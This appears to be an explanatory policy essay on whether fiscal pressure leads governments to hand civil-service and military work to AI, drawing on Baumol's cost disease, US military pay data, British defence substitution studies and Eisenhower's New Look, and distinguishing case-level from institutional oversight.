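# Budget pressure and the delegation of government work to AI

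## What does it mean to hand government work to AI to save money?

Governments in many countries now use AI systems for work that officials or soldiers used to do, and some expect this to save money. In October 2026, for example, the Dutch cabinet announced that it would cut about 25,000 central government posts, roughly one in six, and use more AI to get by with fewer people. According to The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026), most of the cuts will fall on ministries, inspectorates and the agencies that carry out policy, while police and defence are exempt.

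AI is only one of the tools, though. Eric van der Burg, the minister in charge, also wants standard IT systems and fewer rules, and he admits that the government will have to do some things less or stop doing them (Darroch, 2026, *Van der Burg plans to use more AI*). The AI part has not yet been worked out in detail, and the cabinet has promised its goals for the first quarter of 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Netherlands to cut 25,000 government jobs as it turns to AI*).

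So the 25,000 figure doesn't measure how much work AI will take over. Some posts will go because software does the work, some because nobody does it any longer, and some because the public does it instead. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, gives benefits enrolment as an example of work moving to the public, where an online form saves a caseworker's time partly because applicants type in their own details and scan their own documents.

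Delegation means giving a system a task that an official or soldier used to perform, whether that task is advising someone or deciding alone. The system doesn't have to be new or sophisticated, so a 1990s program that applies written benefit rules counts as much as a language model does.

Fiscal pressure is the gap between what people expect a government to do and the money it has or is willing to spend, including savings it imposes on itself. In Williamsport, Pennsylvania, the president of the city council suggested using AI for tasks such as permits because the tax revenue that funds city services was shrinking. The Netherlands has one of the smallest budget deficits in the European Union, and its cabinet chose to save anyway. Both count as fiscal pressure because an agency head with a savings target (an amount of money or number of posts to cut by a set date) faces much the same choices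 wherever the target came from.

Personnel cost is everything a state pays to employ people, including pensions, allowances and health care as well as pay. According to the Roosevelt Institute, American public administrators cost about $63 an hour in wages and benefits. Comparing the cost of AI with an official's salary alone understates what the official costs.

### Degrees of delegation

A state can delegate part of a task to AI or all of it. At the lowest degree of delegation, the system advises. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool estimates the likelihood that a child will leave home within two years because of neglect or abuse, and child welfare staff see the estimate when they choose which cases to investigate. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) quotes the county's assurance that supervisors have "full discretion"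 over these decisions. A military counterpart is the Maven Smart System, American software that gathers intelligence feeds and supports targeting. Maven gives its users a common picture of the intelligence but does not plan missions or direct drones, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

At the next level up, the system proposes a particular action and a person must approve it, but no longer composes the decision. When the London police use live facial recognition, the software offers a match between a passer-by and a wanted face, and officers judge whether the match is right. Green cites research in which officers judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. On the Ukrainian front, software that recognises targets is already routine, and a commander still decides whether to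 strike.

Further up, the system acts and a person may intervene. Under many data protection laws modelled on the European Union's GDPR, an agency's software may issue a decision that takes effect, and an official reviews it only if the person affected asks. Green found a right to such a review in twelve of the laws he surveyed. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on warships finds, tracks and fires on incoming missiles, and a sailor can stop it. Military writers describe this as a move from having a human "in the loop" to having one "on the loop".

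At the highest degree, the system acts alone and nobody can stop a given action in time. Old-fashioned benefit administration comes close to this when software applies the eligibility rules and pays or refuses with no caseworker involved. The discretion that an official once used case by case is now built into the code. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, follow earlier scholars in calling the result "system-level bureaucracy". New York City's chatbot for the public is a smaller and newer example. No official read its answers before they reached the user, and when a journalist asked whether an employer could take a cut of a worker's tips, the chatbot answered yes, although taking a cut is illegal.

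The military example, Russia's V2U drone, fits this degree less clearly. Bondar and Mande call it "fully autonomous", but they also write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest. The V2U probably belongs at this degree for some missions or phases of a mission.

The US Department of Defense's most important distinction is between weapons whose targets a person must approve and weapons that need no approval. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That includes a gun with a sailor ready to stop it as well as a drone with nobody watching. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.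 Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) adds that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems. Bondar and Mande want the American definition to cover the software that assigns targets as well as the weapon that hits them. The definition could soon change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

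The degrees of delegation do not track how advanced the technology is. The French government has given its public servants a conversational assistant that at most advises them, by helping them write and summarise, while simple rule-based programs have been refusing benefits for decades. Rystrøm and colleagues object to sorting systems by their role in a decision, because a system that "suggests" may produce one risk score or several paragraphs of text, and these differ in how far anyone can inspect or contest them. They also found that 41% of the highly cited papers they reviewed on AI in public administration drew conclusions more general than the system under study could support. Much of the record on automated welfare comes from hand-written rules and simple statistical models, so applying its lessons to a language model needs some justification.

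The degree of delegation on paper can also differ from the degree in practice. If an official approves every proposal unread, the system is in effect acting alone. European regulators know this, and the UK Information Commissioner's Office has told organisations that rubber-stamping an automated decision does not make it a human one.

### Checking cases and checking systems

Human oversight is the ability of people to notice, question, stop or reverse what a system does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that having an overseer present does not make oversight reliable. A government can therefore keep someone in the overseer's post who is no longer able to do these things.

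Oversight takes two forms that people often confuse. In case-level review, a person checks individual outputs before or after they take effect, as when an officer looks at a face match or a caseworker reopens a refusal. In institutional oversight, bodies such as auditors, inspectors, testing offices and courts examine a system as a whole. Green uses "human oversight" only for case-level review and argues that governments rely on it far too heavily, because most of the evidence suggests people do it badly. He wants agencies to justify a system in writing, with evidence, and win public approval before using it. But an evaluation he cites found that staff overrode many of the Allegheny tool's errors.

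Either form can shrink while the other stays. Take a Dutch tax official who goes on signing every decision that software drafts. Nothing has happened to case-level review. But the Dutch plan cuts hardest at inspectorates, among others, and the cabinet also wants fewer advisory councils and far fewer than the roughly 400 policy evaluations it now runs each year. If those cuts reach the people who would have examined the tax software, a systematic error could pass through thousands of properly signed decisions before anyone saw the pattern. (The cabinet has not said that they will. Inspectorates look at many things besides software.)

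An agency can also lose nearly all case-level review while institutional oversight stays as strong as it was, or perhaps becomes stronger. For example, software might approve all routine claims with no caseworker involved, while auditors check a sample every month and a court hears appeals.

Armed forces face the same two risks. In June 2026 the American senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the coming update of Directive 3000.09. He asked what would limit the risk if the new version compressed the testing and evaluation of weapons, and he asked the same about any change that curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Gallego was right to list the two separately, because a weapon can be tested for years and still fire with no one watching, or have an attentive operator but hardly any testing.

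### Four claims

The argument that tight budgets will push people out of government decisions consists of four claims:

1. State labour grows dearer faster than budgets allow.
2. This leads states to replace people with machines.
3. Budget pressure also removes or thins the human check on those machines.
4. It does so regularly enough that one could predict it.

Each sounds like a natural consequence of the one before, and none of them is.

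If officials and soldiers become unaffordable, a government can raise taxes, borrow, freeze pay or let queues grow. It can also drop tasks, as Van der Burg expects to do with some of his, or use machines if they can do the job. States buy machines even when labour is no more expensive than before. Warships, for example, carry automatic guns because missiles arrive too fast for sailors to aim at them.

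If states do replace people with machines, the human check may remain intact, because the people who leave may never have been doing any checking. Small strike drones, for example, replace a person at the point of danger but leave the decision to attack with a human commander. Bondar and Mande describe humans on the modern battlefield as extraordinarily expensive, and much of the drones' appeal is that no one is on board. Yet a typical strike with one drone still takes three to six people, including a pilot, an operator watching the sensor feeds and the commander.

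Budget pressure could plausibly erode human oversight of AI because the people who check the software are also a personnel cost. An agency that automates to save on staff loses part of the saving if it then hires staff to monitor the software. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, makes this point about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Overseeing them can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using them, which is that they work without people. But wrong decisions also cost money in appeals and repayments, and a monthly audit of a sample is far cheaper than a caseworker on every file. A rational treasury might therefore keep a good deal of oversight, though whether treasuries do so in practice is an empirical question. Budget cuts can also weaken oversight of systems that a government bought for reasons other than saving money.

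The fourth claim needs the most evidence. Even a long list of cases in which agencies removed the human check to save money would not establish it, because the cases that reach the newspapers and the courts are the ones that went wrong. Predicting erosion from budgets would also require studying agencies under the same pressure that kept their reviewers, and well-funded agencies that dropped them anyway. If both groups are large, fiscal pressure is at most one contributor, and a government's laws or politics may explain more.

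### Other reasons to automate

Governments may also hand work to AI for reasons other than saving money. One is speed, as Bondar and Mande argue that human operators cannot keep up with the data and pace of a war fought by unmanned systems. Another is a shortage of recruits, which left one in four public jobs in Hawaii empty in 2023. A third is the political belief that the state should be smaller, regardless of cost. The Dutch cabinet refers to a "lean" government in its June 2026 letter to parliament, *Modernisering van de overheid* (Dutch Ministry of the Interior, 2026), and Britain's Conservatives promise to reverse a decade of growth in the civil service, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). Vendors also promote their products. At private meetings held by the Roosevelt Institute, technology companies championed AI for public services, while practitioners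 and researchers saw little evidence that it was good enough. Finally, a government may want better decisions. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms make some predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants do, although many algorithms in actual use have had high error rates.

Two of these rival explanations are hard to separate from cost. Agencies often lack recruits because of the wages they offer, and the Roosevelt Institute traces the American vacancies partly to weak pay growth. Governments that want a smaller state pursue it by setting savings targets, which agencies experience as fiscal pressure. The Dutch case combines these motives. The cabinet wants to save money and have a leaner state, and the government told parliament that it also hoped to free scarce workers for the sectors with the worst shortages.

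Speed and vendor promotion are easier to distinguish from cost as motives because the evidence for them is different. A navy that wants speed will automate the firing of a gun even if it keeps every sailor on board, and an agency can buy AI because of a vendor's sales pitch in a year when nobody has asked it to save money.

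## Why do soldiers and officials keep getting more expensive?

The claim that state labour gets more expensive faster than budgets allow is based on a theory that economists now call cost disease. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) asked why reforming American mayors kept running out of money even after looking for waste and corruption. He argued that city services get more expensive because other industries keep becoming more productive.

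### Baumol's argument

Baumol split the economy into two parts. In one, which includes most manufacturing, new machines and methods let each worker produce more year after year. In the other, output per worker rises only occasionally, often because people are paying for the labour itself. People buying an air conditioner don't care how many hours went into it, but a half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour from its five players, and the audience would object if they sped up. Baumol put teaching, policing, hospitals, social services and inspection in this second part.

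Wages connect the two. People can change jobs, so in the long run an office has to raise pay about as fast as a factory does or lose its staff. Suppose an hour of office work always yields *a* cases, while an hour of factory work yields *b*e^(*rt*) goods after *t* years, which means that factory productivity grows at the rate *r*. Both pay the same hourly wage, which starts at *W* and also grows at the rate *r*. The labour cost of one item is the wage divided by the output per hour:

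- Factory: *W*e^(*rt*) ÷ *b*e^(*rt*) = *W*/*b*, which never changes.
- Office: *W*e^(*rt*) ÷ *a*, which grows at the rate *r* without limit.

Dividing the second cost by the first cancels the wage and leaves (*b*/*a*)e^(*rt*). So as long as the office and the factory pay the same wage, the office becomes more expensive relative to the factory no matter how fast wages rise.

Suppose each official in a permit office costs $60,000 a year and decides 1,000 cases, so a case costs $60. If wages across the economy rise by 2% a year after inflation and each official still decides 1,000 cases, then after 35 years an official costs about $120,000 (1.02^35 ≈ 2) and a case costs $120. Factory workers' pay doubles too, but they make twice as many goods, so each item costs the same as before. If the office becomes 1% more productive each year, the cost of a case still doubles, but it takes about 70 years.

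The state can remain affordable even as its work gets more expensive. After 35 years taxpayers' wages have doubled too, so a $120 case costs them as many hours of work as a $60 case used to. In Baumol's simplified economy, labour is the only cost and national income equals the total wage bill. An office that employs one worker in a thousand therefore always costs a thousandth of national income, and an unchanged tax rate can keep paying for it.

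Budgets come under strain when voters want public services to grow in step with everything else they buy, which takes an ever larger share of the workforce, or when revenue falls behind wages. Baumol expected cities to face both problems, since they would have to do more and could not keep raising taxes without driving taxpayers away. He was more hopeful about whole countries. According to *Baumol's Cost Disease in Times of Rising Income Inequality* (2022), the evidence strongly supports his prediction about relative prices, but he was convinced that growing economies could afford to spend a rising share of their income on services such as health care and education.

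### Does an office's output really stand still?

The argument depends on output per official rising slowly or not at all, which is hard to check. Benefit decisions and police patrols have no market price to show what they are worth. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a review of the model, treats measuring service productivity as one of the model's main difficulties. For a long time, statisticians valued much of what governments produce at what it cost to produce. Under that method, ten officials count as producing the same output every year, however many cases they handle, so measured productivity growth is always zero.

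Counting cases is better, but it ignores quality. An office that decides the same number of cases with half the errors has become more productive, but its case count doesn't change. If officials instead double their caseload by reading each file half as carefully, the cost per case halves and the office looks more productive than it is. This matters for oversight because case-level review takes officials' time without adding to the number of cases decided, so an agency that drops it will appear to have overcome cost disease.

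Baumol partly avoided the problem by arguing that in some services people judge quality by the amount of labour, as parents do when they judge schools by class size. The argument has some merit, but it comes close to making his theory true by definition. If quality is defined as the amount of labour, no invention could raise a teacher's productivity.

The objection greatly weakens claims about the cost of a decision or a unit of defence, but it matters much less for claims about the cost of employing a person, because governments record what they pay people. The American military's records are among the best.

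### What an American soldier costs

After inflation, compensation per service member cost 4.1 times as much in the 2026 budget as in 1970, according to a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The cost grew by about 2.5% a year, a little faster than in the permit office.

A soldier costs the government far more than basic pay. A new recruit's basic pay was $2,319 a month in April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Congressional Budget Office's *Military Compensation* (2023) puts the full cost of a typical 22-year-old enlisted member with a family at $110,400 a year. Of that, $67,100 is cash, including housing and food allowances and the tax advantage on them. Another $19,800 goes to benefits in kind, mainly health care, and $23,500 goes toward pensions and health care in retirement.

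The atlas estimates the trend by dividing all compensation in the defence budget by the number of full-time service members. The total includes part-time reservists' pay, so the result overstates what one full-time soldier costs. CBO warns that the figure does not represent an average wage. It is still a good guide to growth, as long as the mix of full-time and part-time troops doesn't change much.

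Official figures for the total cost of the military's people vary widely because they count different things. The administration has requested $205.1 billion for military personnel in 2027, according to the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War, a name the Department of Defense now also uses. The Congressional Budget Office's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026) puts "operation and support" at $558 billion, or 58% of the 2026 request. Mosher (2023), in *Approaches to Reducing the Department of Defense's Compensation Costs*, told a Senate subcommittee on CBO's behalf that military and civilian staff cost $279 billion in 2023. CBO's *Defense and National Security* page gives $600 billion for military compensation in the 2025 request.

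| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $205.1 billion, military personnel, 2027 request | Pay, allowances, bonuses, moves between postings, and money set aside for pensions and for retirees' health care | Current health care, subsidised groceries and child care, civilian staff, veterans' benefits |
| $558 billion, operation and support, 2026 request | The military personnel accounts ($195 billion) plus operation and maintenance ($362 billion) | Buying and developing weapons, veterans' benefits |
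| $279 billion, military and civilian staff, 2023 | The military personnel accounts ($172 billion) plus civilian compensation ($107 billion) | Most current health care, service contractors, veterans' benefits |
| $600 billion, total military compensation, 2025 request | Military compensation in the defence budget plus the veterans' budget | Civilian staff, service contractors |

The 58% overstates the share of the defence budget that goes on people. It includes operation and maintenance, which pays for most civilian staff and for military health care, but also for repairing aircraft and buildings. Mosher estimates that military and civilian staff take about a third of the budget, and that adding service contractors would bring the share to between a third and a half.

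### Why the cost per soldier rose

Costs have risen unevenly, although growth of 2.5% a year suggests the steady force that Baumol's theory would predict. After the United States ended the draft in 1973, the real cost per service member grew slowly until the mid-1990s. It rose by 70% between 1999 and 2011, levelled off, and fell slightly between 2013 and 2021. By the 2024 budget request it was 184% above its 1973 level, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

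An increase of 184% makes the cost 2.8 times as high, well short of the 4.1 times that CBO found when it started from 1970. Two more budgets can hardly explain the gap. A more likely reason is that Congress raised recruits' pay steeply in 1971 to prepare for a volunteer army, though the two estimates may also include different costs. A government that drafts soldiers can pay them less than it would take to get them to volunteer, and the draftees bear the difference. When the draft ended, that hidden cost moved into the budget, so part of the rise since 1970 has nothing to do with productivity.

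Baumol's theory explains rising pay better than it explains the other rising costs. By law, military basic pay rises every year with the Employment Cost Index, which tracks wages in private industry, unless the president or Congress decides otherwise. Over the long run, this index has risen faster than prices. Soldiers therefore benefit from productivity growth in factories and software firms, whether or not anyone can measure their own productivity.

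But in the years of fastest growth Congress raised soldiers' compensation well beyond the index. According to the atlas, compensation for the defence department's civilian staff grew by 29% between 1999 and 2011, while compensation for its soldiers grew by 70%. If the civilian figure is roughly what ordinary wage growth would have produced, cost disease accounts for less than half of the soldiers' increase. Decisions by Congress account for much of the rest. It reformed the pay table from 2000 to keep experienced people, and it granted rises half a percentage point above the index in 2008, 2009 and 2010, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Costs of Military Pay and Benefits in the Defense Budget* (2012). A 1998 formula set the housing allowance to cover 85% of a family's housing costs, and by 2005 the allowance covered all of them.

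Pensions followed a similar course. Congress made them less generous for new recruits in 1986, then in 1999 let soldiers opt out of the change. From 2004 it allowed some retirees to draw both a full pension and disability pay, and in 2005 it improved the benefits of widowed spouses. A new scheme in 2018 cut the guaranteed pension again and added matching payments into a savings plan.

In 2002, Congress created a programme that pays most of the medical bills retired soldiers still face after Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, has paid its share. Nearly ten million people were eligible for military health care in 2012, when about 1.4 million were on active duty. The Concord Coalition's *Compensation Costs Drove Defense Budget Growth* reports that spending on defence health programmes almost doubled between 2000 and 2014, and that a key reason was retirees switching to military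 insurance because it was cheap. Defence secretaries under both parties asked Congress to raise the charges, and it repeatedly refused.

The growth in health costs didn't last, though. In 2012 the Congressional Budget Office projected that military health care would rise from $51 billion in 2013 to $77 billion in 2022, before counting inflation. Mosher puts actual spending in 2021 at about $52 billion. The two figures may not cover exactly the same programmes, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it. Costs turned out to be controllable, or at least to grow more slowly than forecast.

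The 2027 request also mixes formula and choice. The index would give soldiers a 3.6% rise, but the president has proposed 7% for junior ranks, 6% for the middle and 5% for senior officers. In July 2026 the House committees backed the president's figures, while the Senate Armed Services Committee preferred 3.6%. The military may not need the larger rise to find soldiers. The Department of War says recruiting in 2025 was the best in more than 15 years, and an official review of military pay that year called existing compensation "more than adequate" compared with civilian pay. The review also described basic pay as a "blunt and costly instrument", according to the Congressional Research Service, and favoured tools such as targeted bonuses.

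### A dearer soldier in a smaller army

Military compensation fell from 34% of the defence department's budget in 1980 to 27% in 2024, even though each soldier costs much more. The Congressional Budget Office attributes the fall to a smaller force. If an army shrinks by 40% while the cost of each member rises by two-thirds, its total payroll stays the same.

Total military compensation, including veterans' benefits, grew little in real terms for two decades and then more than doubled. The atlas reports that it was 144% higher in the 2024 request than in 1980, and 134% higher than in 1999, which implies a rise of only about 4% between 1980 and 1999. Most of the increase since then went to veterans, whose budget roughly tripled although their number was falling. Veterans' benefits are arguably part of what it costs to employ a soldier, since they help to attract recruits. But they are paid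 decades later from another department's budget, so a general deciding how many soldiers to keep doesn't bear that cost.

Payroll's share of the budget would fall further under the 2027 request. The military personnel accounts, a narrower measure than the atlas uses, took about 22% of the department's spending in 2025 and would take 14% of the request. The share falls because the request as a whole grows by 44%, mostly for weapons and research, and not because the administration is cutting soldiers' pay or numbers. It wants 1,342,900 people on active duty, up from 1,298,099 in 2025, and average cash compensation of more than $90,000 for enlisted personnel, according to the White House's *Department of War* (2026). Operation and support would drop from 58% of the 2026 request to about 44% of the 2027 request.

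Cost per person and payroll share can move in opposite directions for decades. People who argue that soldiers are becoming unaffordable will quote cost per person, and people who think the problem is exaggerated will quote payroll share. Both figures are correct. Cost per person matters when a commander decides whether to add a sailor to a ship, while payroll share matters when a treasury considers whether it can pay for the whole force.

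### Officials: more of them, on slower pay

Civil services in Britain and the Netherlands, by contrast, have grown over the past decade. Britain's shrank to about 384,000 full-time posts in 2016, then grew by a third to about 510,000 by 2024. Leaving the European Union gave ministries work that Brussels used to do, and the pandemic added more. The Dutch cabinet plans to cut 25,000 central government posts, or one in six, which implies that the central government now employs about 150,000 people.

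Pay did not drive the bill up in the same way. British governments froze most public sector pay for two years from 2011 and then held rises to an average of 1% until 2017, which was often below inflation. Baumol wrote that wages in one activity can lag behind those in another, but not indefinitely. The lag seems to end when governments struggle to recruit, as in the American state governments whose vacancies the Roosevelt Institute traced partly to weak pay growth. A treasury can therefore postpone cost disease for years by underpaying its officials, but the problem can return later as a staff shortage.

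The defence department's own civilians are the best-measured officials in these sources. Their compensation grew by 29% in real terms between 1999 and 2011, or 2.1% a year, almost exactly the rate in the permit office. This suggests that Baumol's prediction is about right when a government lets officials' pay follow the market.

Other spending can squeeze an office's budget even if its staff cost no more than before. An ageing population needs more pensions and more health care, and health care is itself one of Baumol's slow-productivity services, so both the quantity and the price go up. Britain's central government also paid more than £100 billion in debt interest in the financial year 2024–25. A finance minister who has to fund these may well look for savings in the civil service. Debt interest is a weaker explanation in the Netherlands, where the deficit is small, but ageing also leaves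 all employers there with fewer people of working age to hire.

### How far the first claim holds

The cost of an American soldier has risen much faster than inflation over more than fifty years, but the budget has been able to absorb the increase. Congress chose much of the steepest growth, spending caps then held costs roughly level for most of a decade, and a smaller force limited the total payroll. Armies that still use conscription don't face the same costs, so the American figures are a poor guide to them.

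The claim is weaker for civil servants. Their pay tends to follow the market over the long run, as Baumol predicted, but governments can hold it down for years. The recent pressure in Britain has more to do with the number of officials and competing demands on the same taxes than with the cost of each official. This affects how much AI could save. A government would have a lasting reason to do the same work with fewer people if pay per head were the problem. But if ministries have taken on more work, they could also save money by dropping some of it, whether or not they use AI.

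Baumol also listed inspection among the services whose productivity grows slowly. If he was right, people who check other people's work get more expensive at the same rate as the people they check, and so will people who check machines, unless checking becomes more productive.

Nobody can say whether the claim holds for service contractors, the private staff who maintain equipment, guard bases and analyse data alongside soldiers and officials. Mosher found that the department reported spending about $95 billion on service contracts in 2022, while the White House budget office recorded roughly $274 billion. Estimates of the number of contractors range from 250,000 to two or three times that. A department that replaces officials with contractors can therefore report a smaller workforce, but nobody can tell whether it has saved money.

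## Have costly soldiers led armed forces to replace people with machines?

When soldiers become more expensive, an army has a reason to produce the same output with more equipment and fewer people, which economists call capital–labour substitution. How far an army substitutes depends on how well equipment can do the soldiers' work. Lorries replaced porters easily, but nobody has found a good machine for searching a village and talking to its residents.

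The elasticity of substitution measures how easily equipment can replace people. It is the percentage change in equipment per soldier divided by the percentage change in the cost of a soldier relative to equipment. If soldiers become 10% more expensive relative to equipment, equipment per soldier rises by about 5% when the elasticity is 0.5 and by 10% when it is 1. If the elasticity is zero, the army keeps the same mix of soldiers and equipment and pays more.

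Suppose an army of 100,000 spends half its money on soldiers and half on equipment, and soldiers then become 10% more expensive. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the army can maintain the same defence most cheaply by employing about 97,700 soldiers and using 2.4% more equipment. Payroll still rises by about 7%. Total spending rises by 4.9%, compared with 5% if the army had changed nothing, so substitution on this scale hardly helps the budget.

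The cost of equipment matters as much as the cost of soldiers, and it has risen too. In Britain, the real cost of each new piece of equipment grew by at least 2% a year over two decades, according to MacDonald's 2010 doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Economics of Military Outsourcing*. The cost of each American soldier rose by about 2.5% a year. If both rates applied to one army, soldiers would become only about 16% more expensive relative to equipment in thirty years. But part of the rise in equipment prices pays for better equipment, so this comparison makes machines look like worse value than they are. RAND's *The Allocation of Military Resources* found that American military equipment was becoming cheaper relative to labour. It recommended labour-saving equipment, and replacing broken parts instead of paying people to repair them.

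### Did armies respond to the price of soldiers?

The obvious way to measure the elasticity is to compare the price of soldiers with the price of equipment, but no good series exists for the price of military equipment. Ridge and Smith, who studied Britain in 1991, found a way round this. If an armed force keeps its costs as low as it can, then under certain assumptions the number of soldiers it employs follows

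ln *L* = *a* + ln *M* − σ ln *W*

where *L* is the number of soldiers, *M* is military output, *W* is real military pay and σ is the elasticity. A researcher can then estimate σ by checking how much the number of soldiers falls when pay rises and output stays the same. Ridge and Smith had no data on military pay either, so they had to infer its effect from a model of how many people want to join up. MacDonald later put together a pay series and estimated the equation directly.

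Smith, Humm and Fontanel (1987), in *Capital-labour substitution in defence provision*, had already looked at differences between countries.

| Estimate | Data | Elasticity | Rise in equipment per soldier if soldiers become 10% dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Several countries in 1976 | About 0.6 | About 6% |
| Ridge and Smith | Britain, 1953–87 | About 1 | About 10% |
| MacDonald | Britain, 1970–2000 | Close to zero | Almost none |
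| MacDonald | Britain, 1970–2006 | Close to zero | Almost none |

MacDonald's estimates have the advantage of using actual pay. They show that when military pay rose, Britain did not employ noticeably fewer soldiers. After the Cold War, the number of soldiers followed the defence budget, falling by roughly 8% to 11% for every 10% cut in spending. It also fell by around 1% a year during the Cold War, regardless of pay. So budget cuts did shrink the British armed forces, but mostly because Britain bought less of everything.

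MacDonald's results may differ from Ridge and Smith's partly because the studies cover different periods. Britain phased out conscription between 1957 and 1963, and the government planned to rely more on nuclear weapons. Ridge and Smith's study includes those years, when the armed forces changed most, and MacDonald's data start after them.

MacDonald treats his estimate as a best guess, and his results have serious weaknesses. He had only 29 yearly observations for the first estimate and 35 for the second, and he used defence spending to stand in for defence output, which nobody can measure well. His pay series leaves out pensions, housing and training, although the full cost of employing a soldier may be twice the basic pay. One of his equations implies that a 10% rise in civilian pay makes 46% more people available to the armed forces, a result he could not explain.

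The method also assumes that armed forces try to keep costs down, and they may not. MacDonald cites evidence that British forces employed more people than they needed. RAND criticised American planners for considering pay and purchase prices but ignoring the other costs of people and equipment. Planners who don't see the full cost of a soldier won't react when it rises.

Yearly data probably also miss some substitution. When pay rises, a navy can't take sailors off a ship that needs them to run its engines, but it can order a new ship that needs fewer sailors, which may enter service ten years later. The elasticity could therefore be close to zero from one year to the next and much higher over thirty years.

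### Eisenhower's New Look

The clearest case of a government replacing soldiers with weapons to save money is the New Look, the defence policy President Eisenhower adopted in 1953. Before he took office, Eisenhower told his future advisers that the United States needed a defence it could afford "for the long haul", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The "New Look"*. John Foster Dulles, his choice for secretary of state, wanted to build up nuclear forces that could strike directly at the Soviet Union and China.

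Saving money was part of the plan from the start. In 1953, officials assessed how nearly balancing the budget in 1954 and balancing it in 1955 would affect national security. They assumed, among other things, that military aid and other support for allies would fall from $5.5 billion to $4 billion, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. NSC 162/2, the National Security Council paper that set out the new policy, had sections on what the country could afford, the supply of manpower and threats to the American economy.

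The official history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, describes a policy of getting as much firepower as possible from fewer men and units. Officials justified it on military grounds, because technology had changed, and as a way to save money. *American National Security Policy* (2002), lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes nuclear weapons as a "substitute for manpower". American forces fell from 3.5 million people to 2.5 million by 1960.

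The New Look doesn't explain all of that drop. The Korean War ended in July 1953, and countries usually send soldiers home after a war. Individual soldiers weren't expensive, because the draft kept their pay low, but a large army still cost a lot because it needed so many people, along with their food, housing and equipment. Eisenhower wanted to avoid the cost of a mass army, which is a different problem from each soldier becoming more expensive over time.

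Nuclear weapons also didn't do the same job as the soldiers they replaced. They could threaten the Soviet Union, but they were of little use in a war like the one in Korea. Under the New Look, the United States expected allied and local armies to fight such wars. To some extent, then, it replaced American soldiers with foreign ones and accepted that it would do less of some kinds of fighting.

### Advance authority to use nuclear weapons

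In the mid-1950s Eisenhower also began to authorise commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him first, a practice historians call predelegation. This gave authority to people rather than machines, but it did remove the president's check on a particular decision. It is therefore a useful test of whether a government that buys weapons to save money also removes oversight to save money.

The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, uncovered much of this history. Eisenhower first approved advance authority to use nuclear weapons in defending American territory against air attack, and then in response to other kinds of attack (National Security Archive). In 1956 the National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* left it to the president to decide what he would authorise in advance. William Burr, an analyst at the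 Archive, traces the detailed instructions of late 1959 to guidelines from May 1957. Senior commanders still held such instructions in the early 1960s (National Security Archive, *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*, 1998).

The authority covered emergencies in which a commander might have no time to seek approval, or no one to ask. For example, if the Soviet Union launched missiles at the United States and nobody could reach the president, the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic could respond with nuclear weapons (National Security Archive). The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces part of the instructions to Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers. One provision covered a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States that had also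 cut off communication with the Joint Chiefs.

Speed and survival explain these conditions much better than cost does. Asking the president costs almost nothing, so a government that wanted to save money would have no reason to limit the authority to cases where he was out of reach. The authority also outlasted the New Look. President Kennedy began enlarging the army again in 1961, but commanders kept their instructions.

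Cost may still have played an indirect part. The New Look, adopted partly to save money, made American defence depend more on nuclear weapons, so it became more important that an enemy couldn't prevent their use by killing the president or cutting the telephone lines. Eisenhower could have spent more on communications that would survive an attack, but instructing commanders in advance was certainly cheaper. However, the declassified papers justify advance authority by the need to respond rapidly to a surprise attack, and none presents it as a way to save money.

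### Why rich democracies buy so much equipment

Rich countries pay their soldiers well and own a lot of military equipment, but that doesn't show that high pay caused them to buy the equipment. They also have more money to spend on it, and their voters may be less willing to see soldiers die.

The political scientist Erik Gartzke has argued that countries build their armed forces from the resources they have most of. A country with a lot of capital and few workers buys equipment, and a country with many poor young men recruits them, whether or not the country is a democracy. This is close to the cost explanation, since workers are expensive where they are scarce. But it concerns lasting differences between countries, so it doesn't imply that a country will buy more machines whenever its soldiers get a pay rise.

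In *The Political Economy of Democratic Militarism*, Jonathan Caverley, a political scientist and former submarine officer, argues that democracy does matter because it affects who pays for defence. In most democracies the voter in the middle of the income range earns less than the average, since a few very rich people pull the average up. If the rich pay a larger share of taxes, this middle voter gets defence at a discount. Conscription removes the discount, because the voter or their children may have to fight. Caverley therefore expects the middle voter to want a force with a lot of equipment and few soldiers, and more strongly so when incomes are more unequal.

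Caverley tested the theory with opinion surveys from several democracies and with case studies, including Britain's expansion of the vote in the nineteenth century, the American war in Vietnam and Israel's war in southern Lebanon. For *Analyses of arming and war*, Caverley (2014) also built a data set with three measures of a country's military capital per person in uniform. In the Israeli surveys, poorer people were more willing to use force. But Israelis pay unusually close attention to national security, so voters elsewhere may think differently.

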